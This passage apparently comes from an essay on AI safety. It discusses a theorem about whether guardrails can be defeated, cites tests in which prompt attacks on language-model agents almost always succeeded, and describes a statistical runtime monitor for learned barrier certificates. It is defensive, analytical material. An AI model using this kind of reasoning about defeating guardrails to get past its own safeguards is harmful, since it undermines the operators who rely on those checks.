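The theorem concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful or whether a guardrail blocks it. It applies even to the checker of a filter that refuses every prompt, which would leave an attacker nothing to exploit. The proof therefore doesn't establish, without a further argument, that for any set of guardrails some prompt defeats it.

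Experience is a stronger reason to expect successful attacks. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time. That evidence is enough to support his recommendations to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks require too many resources, since nobody can show that none exists.

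Continuous monitoring can come with guarantees of its own. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a learned barrier B while the system runs, without knowing the dynamics. Like a neural supermartingale, a valid B must not rise on average. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ(B(x⁺) − B(x)),

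where it chooses λ ≥ 0 before seeing x⁺, and small enough that the factor can't be negative. If B is valid, the score is a supermartingale too, so it reaches 20 during a run with probability at most 5 per cent. If B instead climbs by 0.01 at every step and λ is 10, each factor is 1.1 and the score passes 20 after 32 steps.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, but it doesn't predict an accident. The 5 per cent limit applies to false alarms, not to missed failures. The method was also useful on a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, a system far too complex for a polynomial model. Combining the monitor with a predefined intervention led to fewer unsafe runs. Monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.
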